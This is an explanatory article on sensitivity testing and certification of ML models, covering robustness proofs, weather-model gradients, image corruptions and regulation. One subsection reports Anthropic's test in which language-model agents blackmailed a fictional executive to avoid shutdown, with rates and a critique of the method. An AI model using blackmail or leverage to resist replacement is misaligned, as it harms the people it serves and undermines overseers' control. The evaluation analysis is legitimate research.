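A proof covers every change in a stated set, including untested ones. The simplest kind uses a Lipschitz constant L, which means the output never moves by more than L times the distance the input moves. For the sum of 10,000 inputs, L is 100 when distance is Euclidean. Increasing every input by e moves the input a distance of 100e, so the output can change by at most 100 × 100e = 10,000e, which is exactly how much the sum changes.

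For a classifier whose scores have a constant L, no change smaller than this radius can alter the chosen class:

R = (top score − second score) / (L · √2)

If the scores are 5 and 3, the radius is 1.41 for L = 1 but only 0.014 for L = 100. A wide gap between scores therefore means little unless L is known. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid L, but it is often far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if the network never amplifies a change to any real input that much. Some designers therefore keep every layer's constant at 1 and train the network to produce wide gaps.

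Interval bound propagation works on ranges instead. The program starts with an interval for each input and calculates, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's output. Suppose a small network computes:

y = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 3 − x)

The system accepts a case if y, the sum of two terms, is above 1.4. For x between 1.9 and 2.1, each term lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so y lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and the system must accept. For x between 1.5 and 2.5, each term lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the method gives y a range of 1 to 3. That range extends below 1.4, so the method can't prove that the system always accepts. It does always accept, because one term rises by as much as the other falls and y stays at 2, but the method assumes both terms could be low at once.

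Splitting the range helps. For x between 1.5 and 2, the terms are at least 0.5 and 1, so y is at least 1.5. The same bound holds for the other half, which proves that the system accepts every case. Many verification programs combine tighter bounds with repeated splitting of this kind. A complete method, which always ends with a proof or a counterexample, can take impractically long. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method solves every case quickly.

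### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier adds random normal noise to the input many times, runs the original on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the new classifier's answer cannot change within this distance:

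R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on the standard normal curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the positions are 2.326 and −2.326, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.652 = 1.16. A perturbation at a distance of 1 could change one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

The proof uses the worst-case classifier that fits the observed probabilities. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. Moving the input a distance d towards the boundary lowers the probability of the top class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). The vote stays the same while this probability exceeds one half, which holds for every d below σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

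In practice the tester has to estimate p_A from noisy copies. If all 300 copies get the same class, then, as in the earlier calculation, p_A is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, and the radius for noise of 0.5 is again 1.16. The 300 unchanged outputs provide a worst-case guarantee for the majority vote, because a small shift of the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, but they are almost no evidence about the worst change for the original classifier.

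The guarantee has a chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%. The guaranteed radius also grows slowly with the number of noisy copies. At that risk level, if every copy gets the same label, 300 copies give a radius of 2.0σ and 100,000 give 3.8σ. Certifying one large photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. The original network also has to be trained on noisy images, because they differ so much from ordinary ones that it may otherwise classify the copies badly.

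These guarantees differ in what they cover:

| Method | What it guarantees | Set of changes | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | The network's top class stays the same | All changes shorter than R | Certain if L is a true upper bound |
| Interval bound propagation | The network's output stays in a calculated range | Each input anywhere in its own interval | Certain, but often too loose to settle the question |
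| Randomized smoothing | The majority vote's class stays the same | All changes shorter than R | A stated confidence, such as 99.9% |

A certificate does not show that the predicted class is correct. If a network misclassifies a photograph, a certificate for that photograph shows that the network also misclassifies every photograph within the certified distance of it.

The program that issues the certificates can have faults too. Brau and colleagues describe one that certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although a search found many adversarial examples within that distance. Rounding errors can also make a certificate wrong. So can a common method of calculating L that approaches the true value from below, because stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large.

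### The size of model that verification can handle

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on that year's round of an annual public competition between verification programs. Seven programs competed on 25 sets of problems. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. One program relied on sampling, and its description calls its claims that no counterexample exists "high-confidence but unsound". In one set of problems, every network had counterexamples, some of them deliberately hard for standard searches to find, so any claim to have proved that none existed probably meant a fault in the program.

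The networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but a network's inclusion doesn't show that any program could verify it. Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty, because some networks with tens of millions of parameters had only two or five inputs that could vary. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had only about 70,000 parameters. They classified about 60% of small photographs correctly, and the test allowed each pixel value to change by at most one step out of 255. The report lists four programs that each proved a series of properties of networks for computer systems, in times from 2.5 to 117 seconds.

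Networks designed for certification can be much larger. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained image classifiers of up to two billion parameters with a Lipschitz constant of 1. They trained separate versions for a small and a large radius and tested them on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Radius | Correct on unchanged photographs | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
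| 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The larger model clearly improves on an earlier network with a Lipschitz guarantee, which certified 14.2% at a radius of 1. But it still gets most photographs wrong at that radius, even unchanged ones. Randomized smoothing did better in 2019, with 37% certified at a radius of 1 and 57% correct on unchanged photographs, in a sample of 500. Its guarantee is statistical and takes many runs per photograph, whereas a Lipschitz certificate takes one. Brau and colleagues caution that *LipNeXt* trains with low-precision arithmetic to reduce computation, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the process.

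The Lipschitz approach is hard to apply to language models because standard attention layers, which let each word influence how the network processes the others, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of other image networks. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still describes formal guarantees for large language models as needed but not yet achieved.

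*BEAVER* (2025) provides a narrower kind of proof. It calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has some property, such as containing no private data. It explores possible responses and adds up their probabilities. If responses with a total probability of 0.90 have the property, 0.03 lack it and 0.07 remain unexplored, the true probability lies between 0.90 and 0.97. The method worked on open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. It replaces repeated sampling of one prompt, but a tester needs a new calculation for each rewording.

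Proofs about text usually concern smaller classifiers. In one set of problems from the 2025 competition, a large model turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network of about 4,000 parameters classified the sentence from those numbers. The programs tried to prove that the small network gave one answer throughout a box containing all the tested rewordings of a sentence. The box also includes points that match no sentence, and it may miss rewordings that nobody generated.

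Brau and colleagues describe another approach, which certifies a text classifier against a number of edits. But if a certificate covers replacing any one word, the classifier has to give the same answer when "likely" becomes "unlikely", even if the correct answer has changed.

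## What do results say about the model, the world and behaviour in use?

Every result so far, including the proofs, describes the outputs of a trained system. People who commission a test usually want to know more, such as whether heavy debts cause defaults or how a chatbot will answer next month's customers. A test can help answer those questions only when combined with evidence from outside the system.

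### Four claims and what each one needs

| Claim | Example for the loan model | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The output changed at these inputs | Raising the baseline applicant's debt ratio from 0.30 to 0.50 raised the predicted risk from 8% to 18% | A record of the inputs and outputs, with repeats if outputs vary between runs |
| The input matters this much, on average, over this distribution | The debt ratio accounts for 87% of the variance in predicted risk if the inputs are independent and uniform over the training ranges | Enough draws from the stated distribution, and a standard error |
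| The input has this effect in the world | Heavier debts cause people to default | Evidence about real borrowers whose debts changed, such as an experiment |
| The system will behave this way in use | The lender's system will refuse heavily indebted applicants next year | Evidence that the test's inputs and conditions match those in use, and monitoring in case they stop matching |

A record of how a model's output responded to a single change in its input is hard to dispute, even if the combination of input values is implausible. An average over many such changes holds only for the distribution of inputs used to calculate it, as the earlier reversal of a ranking showed.

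Claims about the world and about behaviour in use need evidence beyond what running the model can provide, and neither claim implies the other. For example, a lending system may reliably refuse heavily indebted applicants even if debt doesn't cause default, or ignore debt even if it does.

### Effects on the prediction and effects on the outcome

Suppose a lender offers a free budgeting course, and its staff recommend the course mainly to borrowers who are already struggling with their bills. Of 1,000 borrowers who took the course, 900 were struggling. Of 1,000 who didn't take it, 100 were struggling. The lender never recorded who was struggling. These are the true default rates (invented, like the other numbers):

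| | Struggling | Not struggling |
|---|---|---|
| Without the course | 30% | 5% |
| With the course | 20% | 4% |

Among those who took the course, 18.4% default (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 4%). Among the others, 7.5% default (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5%). A model whose only input is course attendance learns these two figures, so switching the input from "no" to "yes" raises the predicted risk by 10.9 percentage points.

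The tester changed only one input, so the result is a causal effect on the model's prediction, not on borrowers' actual risk. The course itself lowers a struggling borrower's risk by 10 points and anyone else's by 1 point, an average of 5.5 points over the 2,000 borrowers. A lender that mistook the test result for the course's effect on borrowers might cancel a course that lowers their risk.

If the lender had recorded who was struggling and trained the model on that as well as attendance, switching attendance would lower the prediction by 10 points or 1, in line with the real effect. But no test of the model can show whether the data left out another such input. Changing inputs conditionally, to keep them realistic, doesn't help, because the misleading relationship is in the real data. The lender could find the effect by offering the course to borrowers chosen at random.

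The prediction can also be wrong in use. If the lender enrols everybody, the model will predict a risk of 18.4% for every borrower, but only 12% will default. The model's function hasn't changed, but attendance no longer indicates who is struggling.

Whether the 10.9-point rise is a fault depends on how the prediction should have changed. The rise is correct if the model is used to forecast next year's losses under the present policy. If it is used to decide whom to send on the course, the prediction should fall, so the model fails. Audits that change only an applicant's name treat a changed decision as unfair, and therefore a fault, even if it would match a pattern in past data.

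### Learned and physical sensitivities in cyclone Xynthia

In weather forecasting, a tester can get the expected response from a physics-based simulator. An adjoint is a program that works backwards through a linearised version of the simulator to calculate how much one forecast quantity would respond to a small change in each starting value. The result is the same kind of gradient that standard software computes for a neural network, so the tester can compare the two.

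Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, made this comparison for cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010. They tested SFNO, a neural network that forecasts 73 weather variables over the whole globe in six-hour steps. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Start SFNO from the weather at 12:00 UTC on 26 February and run it six times, using each output as the next input, to get a 36-hour forecast.
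2. Calculate the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay, 0.5 · Σ(u² + v²)/N, where u and v are the east–west and north–south wind speeds and N is the number of grid points.
3. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to every starting variable at every grid point.
4. Compare the resulting maps with those from a 2014 study of the same storm, which used the adjoint of a physics-based model called COAMPS.

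Both sets of maps showed that the winds depended strongly on a narrow filament of moist air within an atmospheric river, a long band of moisture from the tropics. More moisture in the filament and less on either side would have strengthened the winds over the bay. The maps for temperature and wind also had similar shapes, although SFNO's were coarser and generally had lower peaks.

The researchers then changed the starting conditions in the direction of the gradient, by amounts comparable to the error in weather observations. Adding the change raised the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s², and subtracting it lowered the energy by up to the same amount. This confirms that the gradient describes how SFNO responds to changes of a realistic size. The result is weak evidence about physics because the researchers built the change from SFNO's own gradient, and they note that the response was expected.

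Baño-Medina and colleagues describe the comparison as purely qualitative. The two models used different starting data, variables and grids, and calculated kinetic energy slightly differently. The published maps cover only one storm, which was in SFNO's training data. The researchers argue that one storm had a negligible influence on training. They add that a coherent pattern would be evidence of generalisation, while a non-physical one would suggest overfitting.

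By that standard the result is mixed. SFNO's forecast also responded to conditions high in the atmosphere, where the researchers know of no physical link to the winds below. The forecast depended heavily on geopotential, a measure related to the height of a pressure level, and this partly masked the influence of other variables. COAMPS, the physical model, calculates geopotential from its other variables, so it had no sensitivity map for geopotential to compare with SFNO's. The change in starting conditions also affected surface pressure less in SFNO than in COAMPS.

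### Other models and a closer comparison

In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) found larger discrepancies in two other models, the neural network GraphCast and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components. They calculated which conditions would affect the temperature at one point in a jet stream six hours later. The adjoint of a physical model, MPAS-A, showed a wave pattern upstream, where the air came from. GraphCast's temperature map showed sensitivity only at the point itself, and its sensitivities to humidity were about ten times as strong as the physical model's. NeuralGCM reproduced some of the upstream pattern but had noise at several heights.

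Tian and colleagues checked their gradient calculations, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. However, the reference, the adjoint of MPAS-A, leaves out processes such as convection and radiation, whereas GraphCast's gradient includes whatever the network learned about them. Some of the difference in humidity could therefore come from these omissions.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports that Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast's gradient to find corrections to starting conditions that reduced ten-day forecast errors by 86%. The corrected conditions may have been closer to the real weather, or the corrections may have compensated for faults in GraphCast. Testing the same corrections in a different model would help distinguish these explanations.

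A result for one weather model may not apply to another. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) tested several models by adding random noise to their starting conditions. In the strongest version, the noise added to each variable had the same standard deviation as the variable itself. SFNO and Aurora tended to remove the noise and produce realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced it but drifted towards unrealistic weather, and the forecasts of GraphCast and AIFS were severely disturbed. Independent noise at neighbouring grid points is implausible, so the test shows how much the models differ, but not how well they handle ordinary measurement errors.

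Differences between the learned and physical models make all these comparisons hard to interpret. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, removed most of those differences by using a simpler system, a two-dimensional layer of fluid heated from below. They trained four networks on the same 50 simulations and tested them on 20 others. They took the reference gradients from the adjoint of the simulator that produced the data.

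The forecast quantity was the average temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead. If g is a network's gradient and g* is the adjoint's, the relative error is:

E = ‖g − g*‖ / ‖g*‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. Chen and colleagues also calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps have the same pattern and 0 if their patterns are unrelated. The averages below are approximate:

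| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of the gradient | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | 2 | 0.3 |

All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. But the gradients of three networks had relative errors above 1, so by this measure they were less accurate than a map of zeros, which would mean that the inputs had no effect. Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, yet its gradients were no better than those of the worst forecaster.

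A model with small output errors can still have large slope errors. For example, the function x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, while the slope of x is always 1. Training that rewards only accurate outputs creates little pressure to remove such ripples.

Chen and colleagues also tested larger changes, and each network's gradient predicted that network's own response well. The gradients therefore described the networks correctly but the fluid poorly. The experiment shows that accurate forecasts are not enough to justify a claim about physical effects. It covers one idealised fluid, and the researchers regard their explanations for the differences between designs as hypotheses.

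Most real systems have no matching adjoint, so Chen and colleagues used three indirect checks on a network that forecasts El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The network's sensitivities were consistent across 11 El Niño events, predicted its response to larger changes, and agreed with known mechanisms. For example, warmer water in the eastern Pacific and cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic both raised the forecast of a later El Niño.

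Only the agreement with known mechanisms provides evidence about the ocean, because the other checks concern the network. That agreement is a fairly lenient test, since experts may find an explanation for a pattern after they have seen it. The maps kept points that passed a significance test at the 5% level. Even if the sensitivities averaged zero, about 1,000 of the roughly 21,600 grid points on each map would pass the test by chance, so isolated patches deserve little weight. Chen and colleagues call the result consistency with established dynamics rather than direct validation.

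### From artificial to natural changes in images

A claim about behaviour in use depends on whether the changes in a test resemble those the system will meet. The cyclone-removal experiment met this condition by testing on real storms, but image testers often add artificial noise, blur or fog to ordinary photographs. These corruptions are easy to produce and usually leave the correct label unchanged.

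In 2020 there was little evidence that a classifier's results on artificially perturbed images predicted its performance on photographs that differed naturally from the original test set. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. One of the tests of natural differences used ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that other researchers had collected to replicate the original ImageNet test set.

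The researchers first had to separate robustness from general accuracy, because a better classifier tends to score higher on every test. They fitted a curve β that gives the expected accuracy on the new photographs for a given accuracy on the standard ones. They then defined effective robustness as:

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on the new photographs − β(accuracy of f on the standard photographs)

Suppose classifier A scores 80% on the standard photographs and 75% on the new ones, while B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both sets. But if ordinary classifiers that score 80% on the standard photographs score 70% on the new ones, and those that score 90% score 82%, then A has an effective robustness of +5 points and B has −6.

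Among the non-standard classifiers, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial changes. Training on much larger and more varied data helped more consistently than other methods, but the gains were small. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

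Robustness to some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better than average robustness across corruptions did. Brightness and blur were among the better predictors for new sets of photographs, but classifiers trained on images with altered brightness or blur did not do substantially better on those photographs. As in the budgeting example, improving a measure that predicts an outcome may not improve the outcome.

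These classifiers are old, and later results are more varied. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predicted natural robustness much better than others, so the choice of corruptions may matter more than their artificiality.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied models that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. They compared scores on 15 artificial corruptions with scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation between the averages was 0.76, but it varied greatly between individual conditions:

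| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

How realistic an artificial corruption looked to people was a poor guide to how well it predicted performance in real conditions. Artificial snow looked different from real snow but predicted performance well, and artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The low correlation for brightness is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

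Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are, on average, a reliable proxy for real ones. However, they correlated raw scores without adjusting for accuracy on clear images. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on clear images, and each loses 20 points in artificial fog and 30 points in real fog. The two sets of foggy scores are perfectly correlated, but the scores on clear images already give the same ranking. The 2025 result therefore doesn't contradict the 2020 one, which concerned whether scores on corrupted images improve predictions of real-world performance when ordinary accuracy is already known.

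*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) also found a difference between controlled and natural tests when it measured the benefit of pre-training, which means first training a network on a large general data set. Pre-training raised the average score of the network ResNet50 by 22.5 points on controlled data sets (from 60.1 to 82.6) and by 15.2 points on real-world data sets (from 52.6 to 67.8). The data sets differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference arises because the controlled sets are artificial.

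A tester who relies on artificial fog should also collect at least some real foggy images and compare results on the two sets. The comparison should use several models and adjust for their accuracy on clear images.

### Constructed scenarios for language-model agents

An agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions, such as sending emails, as well as to write answers. Testers cannot wait for an agent to meet a rare and harmful situation in use, so they construct one. The best-known example of such a test is *Agentic Misalignment*, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2025.

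In the main scenario, a model handled email for a fictional company. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. The test recorded whether the model used the affair to blackmail him. Anthropic varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions and whether the company threatened to replace the model.

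Either factor was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. When neither was present, no model used blackmail. In the most widely reported version, with 100 runs per model, the blackmail rates were 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The results are good evidence that the factors changed the models' outputs, because Anthropic compared versions of the same scenario with and without each factor. A rate of 96% in 100 runs has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but that reflects only variation between repeated runs of one scenario.

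Critics usually object that the scenario was contrived. It put the threat and the means of blackmail close together and left few other options, so a model might have treated it as a story with an obvious next step. Anthropic acknowledged these limits and noted that real situations usually offer more alternatives. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the post, in which the company said in 2025 that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Anthropic still considered the results a warning, because models from every major developer it tested showed at least some willingness to cause harm.

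The post attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. The evidence is the reasoning the models wrote before acting. But this reasoning is another output, and a model may write a plausible argument that had little effect on what it did. The experiment provides stronger evidence that a threat of replacement raised the blackmail rate than it does for any explanation of why.

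Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the scenario was a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If this reflects what the model would do in a real situation, a contrived scenario could underestimate the danger. For example, if half the runs fell into each group, the overall rate would be 30.8%, well below 55.1%.

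However, the tester didn't set the model's statement, so it is not a factor in the experiment. The model might have been more likely to mention a test in runs where it was inclined to act cautiously. The difference between 55.1% and 6.5% therefore doesn't show that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail.

A better test would vary how realistic the scenario is. The tester could hide the same facts among hundreds of routine emails, offer more ways to respond, or replace invented documents with ones that resemble a real company's. Running each version with and without the threat would show whether realism changes the threat's effect. If the effect disappears when the facts are harder to find, the original rate mostly reflects how the scenario presented them. If it persists across many scenarios, a claim about behaviour in use becomes more credible.

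Even then, the tester would need to know how often such situations occur. The rate of harm in use is:

rate in use = Σ P(situation) × P(harm in that situation)

Suppose one task in a million resembles the scenario, and a model causes harm in 96% of such tasks. Across ten million tasks a day, that would mean about ten harmful acts. A high rate of harm in a contrived scenario can therefore be compatible with a very low rate across all tasks, which can still be a serious problem.

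### What official texts ask for

For fifteen years, the main guidance for US banks was *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which federal supervisors issued in April 2011. It recommended checking how small changes in inputs affect outputs, and varying several inputs together to find unexpected interactions.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026, does not mention sensitivity analysis by name. It describes model testing more generally, including tests on new data and comparisons of alternative assumptions. It also recommends comparing outputs with real outcomes, monitoring for changes in clients and market conditions, and doing further analysis before using a model for a new purpose. These checks are relevant to claims about how a model behaves in use, but the guidance leaves the choice of sensitivity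 tests to the bank.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance covers ordinary statistical models and most other AI, but excludes generative and agentic AI. It would therefore cover the numerical loan model in this account, but not a language model that scores written applications. Under the guidance, banks choose suitable controls for excluded systems through their own risk management.

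Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

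These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission, but later legislation postponed them. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of products. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it includes Article 15, which is in Section 2.

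Article 15 doesn't prescribe a particular sensitivity test, range of inputs or number of runs. Two developers could therefore both call their systems robust, even if one tested small random changes and the other tested severe faults.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a claim only if the report gives them enough detail to see which inputs it covers. A report on a sensitivity test should disclose:

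- **The system.** Give the version and settings, and for a language model the full prompt template and any tools. A result for a model alone may not apply to a product built around it.
- **The changes.** List the baseline, factors and levels, and explain the choice of ranges.
- **The input distribution.** Describe how the tester drew the inputs and handled dependence between them. Report how many were implausible combinations or out of range, and how the tester checked.
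- **The output measure.** Explain the scoring rule and any threshold.
- **The expected response.** State what the output ought to do, where that expectation comes from, and whether the tester set it before seeing the results.
- **The uncertainty.** Report the number of independent cases separately from the number of repeats. For a result of "no effect", give the smallest effect that the test could reliably have detected.
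- **The selection.** Report every condition the tester tried, along with crashes and discarded runs. Otherwise, readers can't tell a typical result from the worst of 500 attempts.
- **The link to the claim.** For a claim about the world, give the evidence for a causal effect. For a claim about use, compare the test inputs with real ones and give the dates of both.

For a test like the earlier one with 300 prompts, a useful statement would be: "We drew 300 customer messages at random from those sent in March and added one random typing error to each. Version 4.2 classified each message the same way with and without the error, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of change is about 1% for messages and errors of this kind." "The system is robust to typing errors" would be less useful because it omits nearly all of these details. The date also lets readers consider whether the customers have changed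 since March.
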